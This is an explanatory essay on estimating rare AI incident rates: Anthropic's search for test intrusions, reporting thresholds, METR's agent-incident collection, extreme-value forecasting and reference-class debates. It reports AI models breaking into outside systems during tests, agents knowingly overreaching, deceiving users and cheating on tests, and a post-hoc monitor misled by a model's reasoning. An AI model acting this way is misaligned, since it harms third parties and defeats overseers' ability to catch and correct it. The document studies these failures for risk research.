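In August, Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, when it found a batch that the search had missed. The batch contained a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. On 9 September, Anthropic reported that the scan had found the same four intrusions and no others of similar or worse severity.

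These events support two readings, and the first is that detection was poor. On 22 July, Anthropic knew of no outside organisations that its models had broken into. The January intrusion took about eight months to become public.

Anthropic's routine monitoring missed all four intrusions when they happened, which is evidence about d. If it had had a better than 53 per cent chance of catching each one, it would have missed all four less than one time in 20. This limit on d is weak, and it is weaker still because all four intrusions happened in tests from the same supplier with the same kind of fault, which makes them closer to one repeated oversight than to four independent trials.

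The other reading is that severe events were rare. How rare depends on what counts as exposure.

| Exposure | Size | Runs with an intrusion | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in the first search | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Transcripts that the wide scan flagged | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wide scan | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The highest rate is nearly 3,000 times the lowest. The bottom row is the least informative, because in many of its 481 million transcripts the model had no task resembling a cyberattack and perhaps no way to reach the internet. The top row also has a problem, because in those runs Anthropic had told the model to break into a computer and had left off safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

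The scan found no other intrusions in 481 million transcripts, but this is reassuring only if it was good at finding them. It did find all four that Anthropic already knew about, a result consistent, at the 95 per cent level, with a scan that catches as few as 47 per cent of such cases. If its misses were independent, even a scan that poor would have only about a 4 per cent chance of missing all five if there were five more. On that assumption, there were probably no more than a handful of others in the transcripts.

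The assumption is open to doubt, because Claude was reviewing Claude's own transcripts. Anthropic separately tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They caught the other intrusions but would have missed the one that worried Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning in that run led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. If one transcript can mislead a reviewer in this way, similar ones could too. The wide scan did find that intrusion, so its method did not fully share this weakness.

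The scan is good evidence that severe intrusions were rare per run. But before July, the fact that Anthropic knew of no intrusions was very little evidence of that, because nobody had searched for them. Both can be true because there were so many runs.

METR (2026) also searched its own tests and reported on 31 August that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This adds some support to the view that the rate is low, but METR called the scan initial, and Anthropic's initial search missed a batch.

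Less serious incidents continued to emerge. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic considered them significantly less severe than the earlier intrusions and said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact. The Philadelphia tip became public the same week. The September scan had found no further cases of similar severity, but that was consistent with several smaller incidents that were not yet public.

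In its October report, Anthropic did not name the organisations involved in the cases, partly at their request, and gave less detail than usual to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but the missing information makes it harder for a database editor to tell whether two reports describe the same event.

### Thresholds for reporting

Laws that require companies to report incidents should make the record less dependent on chance and goodwill, but they apply only above a threshold. California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, uses the case to argue that the rules have gaps. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation, nor do they require developers to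 routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

Some threshold is necessary, because a regulator that received a report of every failed test would have trouble finding the important reports. But a low count then shows, at most, that few incidents met the threshold. If the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify, a year without a mandatory report in California could include several similar break-ins.

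GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use, which is where the July intrusions occurred. Developers would have to keep specified data, and actions could be traced more reliably to the agent responsible. These measures would make it easier to recognise an incident and reconstruct it later. GovAI also suggests trying out "safe harbour" arrangements to encourage early and candid disclosure. If governments adopted all these measures, the number of recorded incidents would probably jump, even if the systems were no more dangerous than before.

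Investors see even less of the record. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 of 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, to 21 US-listed companies. They then searched the annual, quarterly and current reports each company filed with the US securities regulator over the next 12 months.

| What the company's filings contained | Incidents | Share |
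|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3 per cent |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0 per cent |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6 per cent |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2 per cent |

For someone relying on filings alone, the detection probability for these incidents was therefore about 1.3 per cent, which raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 230/n. That calculation leaves out every incident that never reached a public database.

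The low share does not mean that companies broke the rules. Disclosure under securities law depends on what a reasonable investor would consider important, and Chincholikar and Chawla classed 215 of the 307 incidents as causing only limited harm. They do not claim that any company had a duty to disclose. They also did not search press releases or blog posts, where a company could have discussed an incident.

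The incidents that did appear tended to have financial or legal consequences. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million at Cruise. It is unclear whether more harmful incidents were more likely to appear. Counting incidents with only a legal consequence, two of the 42 severe incidents appeared, compared with four of the 215 limited ones. With so few cases, the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting even a threefold difference.

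Chincholikar and Chawla also checked how much their search had missed. For 40 incidents where it had found no specific disclosure, they read the relevant filings in full and again found none. The same reasoning as the rule of three puts the miss rate below 7.2 per cent. At that rate, the search could have missed up to about 21 disclosures across all 300 such incidents, three times the seven it found. Even then, about nine in ten of the 307 incidents would have had no specific disclosure, so the main result would change little.

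Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the 307 incidents. The study excluded another 243 because they involved private companies and 398 because the database named no identifiable organisation, so its results don't show how disclosure works for those incidents.

### A collection of what someone caught

Some collections focus on the behaviour that worries AI safety researchers most. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gathers cases in which AI agents acted clearly against what their users wanted. It held 44 cases in June 2026. METR scored each one for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection).

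Twenty-five of the cases involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

That conclusion is correct for the 44 cases, but they don't show that it holds for AI agents in general. If an agent had successfully erased the evidence, nobody would have known to add the case. The collection would contain no such incidents whether they never happened or happened regularly, so in the previous section's terms, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Other evidence may well suggest that agents could not do this in early 2026. METR, for instance, thought the agents' observed abilities fell well short of setting up a rogue deployment that could withstand a determined effort to shut it down. The absence of such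 cases from a list of detected cases adds almost nothing to that evidence.

Eighteen of the cases came from METR's own tests, two from companies that shared them anonymously, and 24 from public documents. Anthropic's published reports on its models supplied 21 of those 24, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three. Ranking the companies by these numbers would penalise Anthropic for publishing more. METR does not do this, and it states that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or did not report.

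METR also left out cases it knew about. It judged more than 100 solutions in its tests to be cheating, but the collection includes only the ones it found most interesting. The 44 cases are useful as examples of what agents can do, but they don't show how often agents do it.

### When press attention inflates the count

Missing incidents make a record look too reassuring, but press attention can make it look too alarming, most simply when many articles cover the same incident. The 75 self-driving car incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied had generated 565 press reports, or about seven and a half each. Counting articles instead of incidents would give a famous crash many times the weight of an obscure one.

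Attention can also make a claim sound better supported than it is. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database published a blog post stating that fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of people) had become a standard business model. Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline attributing a similar claim to a "study". Abraham and colleagues, one of whom works for the group behind the database, cite this as an example of how much demand there is for such statements and how carefully people should make them.

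An incident's entry date can also be later than the incident itself. The database gained 109 entries between February and April 2026, but Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns that they do not all describe events from those three months. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws on news coverage. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, but the intrusions occurred between April and July, and Anthropic announced them on 30 July. On a chart arranged by entry date, they would look like a new problem in September.

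The raw count of deepfake incidents in the database stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. After Abraham and colleagues adjusted for press attention and the availability of deepfake software, the upward shift appeared earlier, in March 2022. They had to estimate availability from the popularity of eight software projects, so the exact month is uncertain.

Large totals from inside AI companies need the same care. In *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour. Many were not public, which supports the view that public records miss a lot. But the total included unsuccessful attempts and some tests in which staff deliberately tried to make the models misbehave, and most cases had caused no known harm. The companies also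 do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so problems in a few per cent of them would be enough to produce a total that large.

A sudden rise in recorded incidents can also come from people looking harder for them. Between 22 July and 9 September 2026, the number of intrusions that Anthropic knew its models had committed rose from zero to four, but all four had happened before the search began.

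## Failures too rare to appear in a small sample

Better detection only helps with incidents that have already happened. Even if testers catch every failure in a trial, the trial may be too small to include a rare failure that will matter later.

Suppose an AI system gives a dangerous answer to one query in ten million. The chance of seeing such an answer in 10,000 tests is about 0.1 per cent, but a billion queries should produce about 100. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean tests rule out failure rates above 3 in 10,000, so a billion queries could still produce up to 300,000 dangerous answers. Testers would need 30 million clean queries to lower the limit to one in ten million. For this reason, Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect events that developers never saw in testing to become prominent after release.

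Testers also tend to ask each question only once or a few times, although a language model can answer the same question differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful questions, without any tricks to get round safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the questions when it chose the most likely word at each step. When the researchers drew 10,000 varied answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

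Another AI model judged the answers, so some of that rise could be false alarms. A judge that mistakenly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would do so at least once for 63 per cent of the questions. Olmo's lower figure suggests that the judge made such mistakes less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

### Forecasting from the worst test queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate the risk of a large deployment from a small test in which nothing went wrong. The method relies on each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the behaviour in question. Testers can estimate this by asking the same query many times. For one specific answer, they can calculate the probability directly from the probabilities the model gives to each word.

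A query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will almost always look harmless if testers ask it once. But it is far more likely to cause trouble than a query with a probability of one in a trillion, and the method uses that difference.

The developer then ranks the test queries by probability and looks at the highest values. In a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest probability is roughly the level that one query in 100 reaches, and the highest is roughly the level that one in 1,000 reaches. A developer who expects 100,000 queries wants to know the level that one in 100,000 reaches, which is beyond any value in the test.

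To get there, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

Score = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect the highest scores to follow a straight line:

Score that one query in n reaches ≈ c + k × ln n

The researchers estimate c and k from the ten highest test scores, extend the line to the size of the deployment, and convert the result back into a probability. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries and the other two are forecasts.

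| Level that a query reaches | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| One query in 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million |
| One query in 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One query in 10,000 | −1.53 | 1 in 100 |
| One query in 100,000 | −0.83 | 1 in 10 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.69 to the score. Testers who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no dangerous answers, but the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce a dangerous answer about one time in ten.

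Jones and colleagues tried this on queries that sought information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86 per cent. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

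The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so these forecasts erred towards caution, but the low ones would still have made the model look safer than it was.

The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one dangerous answer across a whole deployment. That chance could be high even when no single query was especially risky, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

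All of this assumes that test and deployment queries are random draws from the same pool, but Jones and colleagues say that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it. Their deployments were also at most about a thousand times larger than their tests, while a popular chatbot receives billions of queries.

### When the test lacks a kind of query

A small test can miss the queries that matter most, even when it is drawn at random from the same pool as the deployment queries. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) demonstrated this in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* with a game in which a model had to keep a password secret. About 0.32 per cent of the prompts were attacks that a program had optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts has an 87 per cent chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94 per cent chance of containing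 at least one. A forecast made by fitting a line to the scores of the ordinary prompts doesn't account for the optimised ones, so it comes out too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum designed the game to cause this problem, but they also found it in real conversations. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they picked to illustrate a large error, the actual value was about 60 times the forecast.

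This is much worse than the 34 per cent that Jones and colleagues reported. One likely reason is that their queries about each substance all came from one model following one set of instructions, so they were probably more alike than the prompts real people write.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They trained models so that the worst scores lay closer to the line, which cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game. Gentler training cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. They have tried this only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that training a model against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety.

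### Measuring rare failures with fewer runs

Other researchers sample from a related model in which the failure is common, then correct for the difference between the two models. Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of a model by adjusting its internal activity. They then use importance sampling, which weights each harmful answer from the unsafe version by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the unsafe one. If 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely than the unsafe version to give each of those 50, the estimated rate for the original is 0.1 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. In their experiments, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

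They also found that an accurate estimate for one query may not hold for the next. They had another model reword 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick anyone. For one question, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 under the worst rewording. Estimates from 30 per cent of the rewordings predicted the worst case among the rest, but this was a fairly easy test because both groups contained versions of the same questions.

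In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a version that no longer refuses harmful requests. They measure how often various blends comply, fit a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, and extend it to estimate the original model's rate. They tested how well this method identified requests that the model Qwen 3 4B complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts. It matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs. They caution that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not appear in other settings.

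*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studied models that sometimes wrote insecure code. In one example, 2,000 runs of each model typically contained no failures, so they could not show whether safety training had helped. The paper's method estimated failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 from around 1,000 labelled runs, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

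In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested methods for estimating probabilities as low as one in a billion, though only for single-word outputs from very small models. Their own method usually did best when underestimates and overestimates were treated as equally bad. When underestimates were treated as much worse, an older method that tended to overestimate could do better. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably choose the older method, but someone who has to investigate every alarm might not.

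These methods let developers learn much more when a test finds no failures, but someone must first specify the failure and the kinds of query to try. The methods also generally require access to the model's inner workings or word probabilities, which outsiders often lack.

### When a few events do most of the damage

A company can know its failure rate exactly and still misjudge its risk, because the harm per incident may vary enormously. The Pareto distribution is a standard way to describe such losses. If m is the smallest loss, the chance that a loss exceeds x is:

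Chance of a loss above x = (m/x)^α

The number α is the tail index, and a lower value means a heavier tail. When α is above 1, the average loss is αm/(α − 1), and the worst fraction q of events accounts for this share of the expected loss:

Share of expected loss = q^(1 − 1/α)

If the smallest loss is $10,000 and the tail index is 1.1, the average loss is $110,000, although half of all losses are below $19,000. The worst 1 per cent of events, those above about $660,000, account for 0.01^0.091, or about 66 per cent, of the expected loss.

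Suppose the company has had 50 incidents. The chance that none of them belongs to the worst 1 per cent is 0.99^50, or about 60 per cent. In that case, the average recorded loss will be about $38,000, roughly a third of the true average. The company could forecast next year's number of incidents perfectly and still underestimate their cost by the same factor.

| Tail index | Share of expected loss from the worst 1 per cent | Average of the other 99 per cent, relative to the true average |
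|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 2 | 10 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 1.5 | 22 per cent | 79 per cent |
| 1.1 | 66 per cent | 35 per cent |

Missing the worst events hardly matters when the tail index is 3, but when it is 1.1, even a long record may not be enough to estimate the expected loss. A record of a thousand incidents would then have a 37 per cent chance of including none of the worst 0.1 per cent, which account for 53 per cent of the expected loss. A record can also overstate the expected loss, since a single loss of $10 million among 50 incidents would add $200,000 to the average.

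If the tail index is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average, and the average of a real record tends to keep rising as the record grows. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) collects estimates in this range: 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents, about 0.7 for some wind disasters and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. Estimates for earthquakes run from 0.6 to 1.5. Actual losses have a ceiling, such as the value of everything that could be destroyed, so a true average exists, but it depends heavily on events close to that ceiling, which may never have happened.

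### The long peace

Researchers have argued for years about what they can infer from a quiet period when losses are heavy-tailed, mainly using the example of war. No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. Some scholars see this "long peace" as a sign that the world has become less violent, while others think it could be luck.

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) examined 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years. They estimated a tail index of about 0.67, low enough to imply an infinite average death toll. Since no war can kill more people than are alive, they recalculated with the world's population as a ceiling. For the larger conflicts, with death tolls scaled to today's population, the average came to about 37 million deaths, roughly twice the average in the historical record.

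Conflicts with at least 5 million casualties began 93 years apart on average. Cirillo and Taleb therefore thought that 60 years without one was far too short to show that the danger had fallen. If such wars start at random at a constant rate, the chance of a 60-year gap is about 52 per cent. Scaling past death tolls up to today's population shortens the average gap to 35 years and lowers the chance to 18 per cent, which is still unremarkable. They concluded that the data were evidence neither for nor against a lasting change.

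Aaron Clauset reached a similar conclusion in a 2018 study of wars between states. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) counts 95 such wars between 1823 and 2003. Clauset called the deadliest quarter "large", meaning they had at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began before 1940, about one every six years, and five began from 1940 onwards, about one every 13 years.

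Clauset then simulated many alternative histories. He kept the dates on which wars began but drew their sizes at random from the historical list, so the chance that any given war would be large never changed. Sixty-two per cent of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. He estimated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years before it was statistically distinguishable from luck.

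The 62 per cent figure covers peaceful stretches anywhere in the 181 years. Someone who had chosen 1940 to 2003 in advance would expect about 8.5 large wars at the long-run rate, with about a 15 per cent chance of five or fewer. Five large wars would be about twice as probable if the rate had halved, so the long peace is weak evidence that war has become rarer. Clauset accepts that some change may have occurred and argues only that it cannot have been dramatic.

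Other studies do find a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the full range of war sizes instead of only the largest and found that the most likely turning point was 1950. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, also detected a shift around 1950, as well as around the 1830s, 1910 and 1994. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds a decline only when it divides deaths by world population. Clauset objects to this step because it assumes that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent.

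These findings conflict less than they seem to. Wars of ordinary size are common enough for a change in their pattern to show up within decades. The largest wars account for most of the deaths, but they are so rare that the same decades provide little evidence about them.

### Whether AI losses are heavy-tailed

Nobody has enough data on AI losses to estimate a tail index with confidence. Trout and colleagues say only that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if people make little effort to control the worst risks. Insurers normally become safer by selling more policies, but with a heavy enough tail, each new policy adds more exposure to catastrophe than its premium can cover.

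Computer security is the closest comparison. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found a tail index of about 0.7 for the number of people whose personal data is lost in a single event, regardless of the organisation's type or size. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) combines ordinary and catastrophic cyber losses and finds it plausible that both follow a single power law, the pattern in the Pareto formula, with implications for losses of $100 billion and more. This is weaker evidence than a demonstrated fit, especially for losses that large.

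Heavy tails are likely in AI harms because a single model can serve millions of customers, so one fault can harm many of them at once. Chincholikar and Chawla recorded mostly limited harms and two very large losses, which is loosely consistent with this pattern. But companies have more reason to report large losses than small ones, so their filings can't show the shape of the distribution.

Many AI harms have a natural limit. A chatbot that invents a refund policy for one passenger costs the airline one refund, and a company can cap an agent's spending. A clean record is better evidence of low risk for products like these than for an agent that can change software that thousands of businesses depend on.

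### Whether small accidents come first

If small and large accidents follow one power law, small ones will usually come first because there are more of them. With a tail index of 1.1, there are about 13 losses above $10 million for every loss above $100 million, so the first loss above $10 million has about an 8 per cent chance of also exceeding $100 million. With an index of 0.7, which means a heavier tail, that chance rises to 20 per cent, so a smaller accident is less likely to come first as a warning. If the power law holds, an absence of medium-sized accidents is evidence against large ones.

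The argument fails if large accidents have a different cause from small ones. The password game is a small example, because no number of ordinary prompts would have shown how the model responded to optimised attacks. A model that gains a dangerous ability has no earlier record of misusing it. An AI system that behaved well until it had an opportunity to do great damage would also cause few small accidents beforehand, though whether any system would behave that way is a separate question.

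OpenAI's staff saw early signs weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. This gives some support to the hope that there will be a warning before such failures, although the break-in still happened.

People can also act without a warning accident. Governments understood the destructive potential of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one.

### Disasters that leave no observers

No human record can include a catastrophe that wiped out humanity, because nobody would be left to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called this gap the "anthropic shadow". They argued that it leads people to underestimate the risk of events that can destroy all observers, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

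Imagine 100 planets with intelligent life, each with a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe during some long period. A catastrophe kills everyone nine times out of ten. About 50 planets suffer one, and five of those still have observers. Of the 55 planets with observers, only five, or 9 per cent, have a catastrophe in their past. Observers who used that figure to estimate the risk would put it at 9 per cent when it was 50. If no one ever survived a catastrophe, the figure would be zero however high the risk was.

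In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the claim that this creates a bias like ordinary survivorship bias. Thomas argues that survivors know their planet's history and also that they survived, and survival is more probable if the risk is low.

In the earlier example, a technology had either a 10 per cent or a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a serious accident, and five years without one gave a likelihood ratio of 0.59. If any accident would kill everyone, the chance of surviving those years equals the chance of having no accident. The ratio is therefore still 0.59 and needs no correction.

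The answer changes only if one takes survival for granted. The ratio is then 1, because survivors are certain to find no extinction in their past under either hypothesis. But this ignores the evidence that survival provides. Someone who survived 20 rounds of Russian roulette, spinning the cylinder each time, should suspect that the gun was not loaded, even though they could not have observed the other outcome.

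Survivorship bias arises when an investigator who would have been present whatever happened looks only at survivors. Suppose 100 companies each have a 10 per cent chance per year of an AI failure that puts them out of business. After five years, about 59 remain. A researcher who surveys them finds 295 company-years without a ruinous failure, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 per cent a year, a tenth of the true rate. The survey would have found no ruinous failures however common they were, but the researcher can correct the estimate by including the 41 companies that closed.

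## Base rates for a technology that keeps changing

A researcher can correct that survey of surviving companies by adding the 41 that closed, because everyone agrees they belong in it. With AI, people often don't agree on which cases belong in the reference class, and that choice can determine the estimated rate before anyone counts incidents.

### Choosing the past cases

Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent edit its customer database and asks a consultant how likely the agent is to cause a serious loss in its first year. The consultant has records from 1,000 companies that already use agents. The figures in the table are invented.

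| Past cases | Companies | Serious losses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies that use agents | 1,000 | 10 | 1 per cent |
| Those whose agents can change a database | 50 | 5 | 10 per cent |
| Those whose agents can change a database and run on the same model | 2 | 0 | 0 per cent, with an upper limit of 78 per cent |

The new company will belong to all three groups. Only 5 of the 950 companies without database access had a serious loss, so access clearly matters, and there is good reason to reject the 1 per cent figure. Two companies are far too few to show whether the model matters as well. Narrowing the group makes the past cases more like the new one but leaves fewer of them to count.

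An event can have a different frequency in each class it belongs to. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it is a familiar objection to the view that a probability is simply a frequency. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the other main theories of probability face versions of it too, including the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief. A forecaster therefore can't avoid the problem by calling a number a personal judgement.

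The choice of which past cases to base an estimate on often makes little difference. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) suggest that estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20 per cent depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. The choice is harder for political events. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that one could still compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction caused by AI is much further from any past case than a Greek exit was.

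### Whether extinction has a reference class

The usual way to justify a probability of extinction from AI to a skeptic is to count similar events in the past. People have used the extinction of animal species, upheavals such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. The main uncertainties are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that none of these comparisons is informative about either.

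A forecaster could instead calculate the probability from a theory of how the event happens, as astronomers do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics links an asteroid's size to the energy it releases, so they can estimate how often a catastrophic one hits without having seen one. No comparable theory connects small AI failures to the end of humanity.

The remaining evidence is the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a habit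 of overestimating rare dangers.

That goes too far, because much of the hundred million is needed only because the two forecasters are given different events, which adds luck to the comparison. If they forecast the same events, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1 per cent. The objection does hold for extinction. A thousand rare events is also still a lot to wait for, and skill at forecasting floods or bankruptcies may not carry over to AI.

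Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as research, but they worry that a government may use them to restrict people's freedom, for instance by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly. The government would then owe those people an explanation, and a forecaster's guess doesn't provide one. They also suspect that the guesses are too high, partly because people who believe AI is enormously powerful are more likely to work on it. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how large the error is.

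None of this shows that the risk is low. The blogger Scott Alexander made that point a year earlier in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of such a radical technology and that society should go ahead with it. Alexander's "safe uncertainty fallacy" is concluding that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, they would have no base rate for such visits, but that would not make the ship safe.

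Alexander also shows how two people can argue endlessly by citing different reference classes. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, so the risk from a new one looks close to 0 per cent. But a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier human-like one about a dozen times, and the earlier one disappeared each time, so the risk looks close to 100 per cent. More careful statistics barely narrow the gap, since Laplace's rule of succession gives 1 per cent for inventions and 93 per cent for successor species.

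Both reference classes have obvious faults. Most inventions could not act on their own, and some of the earlier species may have evolved into the later ones instead of being killed off by them. But deciding how much these faults matter requires an argument about AI, which counting past cases can't provide.

Alexander put the risk of extinction at 33 per cent. He also holds that somebody who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 per cent chance and must argue for any other figure. This is in tension with another part of his essay, where he rejects giving each of 100 possible outcomes a 1 per cent chance, because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The 50 per cent rule also depends on how one divides them, since applying it to extinction means taking "everyone dies" and "not everyone dies" as the natural division.

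### Starting from past catastrophes

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt looked for a reference class that was less obviously chosen to fit a conclusion. In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* (2022), he counted events that killed at least 1 per cent of the world's population within a decade. He found 11 since 1500, all wars, famines or epidemics, which is a rate of about 2 per cent a year. Events ten times as deadly were roughly ten times as rare, so the rate for one that kills 10 per cent of humanity is 0.2 per cent a year, or about 5 per cent over 25 years.

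Steinhardt argued that novelty alone does not put AI far above this base rate, because there have been many new technologies and none has caused a catastrophe on this scale. A higher estimate, in his view, requires showing that AI resembles the things that have caused such catastrophes. He thought it did, because AI can copy itself, as germs do, and AI systems could work together, as groups of people do in wars. He expected AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5 per cent.

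Two-thirds of his 15 per cent total is therefore a judgement about AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor could reject while accepting all his historical figures. The base rate still helps anyone who objects to the 15 per cent see which part to argue about.

Steinhardt also asked whether years are the right measure of exposure. World output has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the 1,900 years before. If catastrophes kept pace with economic growth, recent decades would have had many more of them than earlier ones. He saw no sign of this in his data, where the clearest change was a calm period that began in the 1950s.

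His pattern can't be extended to extinction, and he doesn't try to extend it. If it were extended that far, it would imply a 0.02 per cent chance each year of an event that kills everyone. At that rate, humanity's chance of surviving for 200,000 years, roughly its age, would have been about four in a billion billion. The largest catastrophes, at least those from natural causes, must therefore be rarer than the pattern implies, but a list of wars and famines can't show how much rarer.

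### The forecasting tournament of 2022

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of forecasting events such as elections and conflicts) spent months estimating risks to humanity and trying to change each other's minds. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the best exercise of its kind. They give these figures for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

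| | A quarter of the group was below | Median | A quarter of the group was above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25 per cent | 3 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 per cent | 0.38 per cent | 1 per cent |

The experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', and the experts differed from each other by an even larger factor. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI. We would expect this if the evidence were weak and people's estimates depended mostly on their starting beliefs. The doctors who saw the same 167 patients likewise reached different estimates for the new dye because they started with different beliefs.

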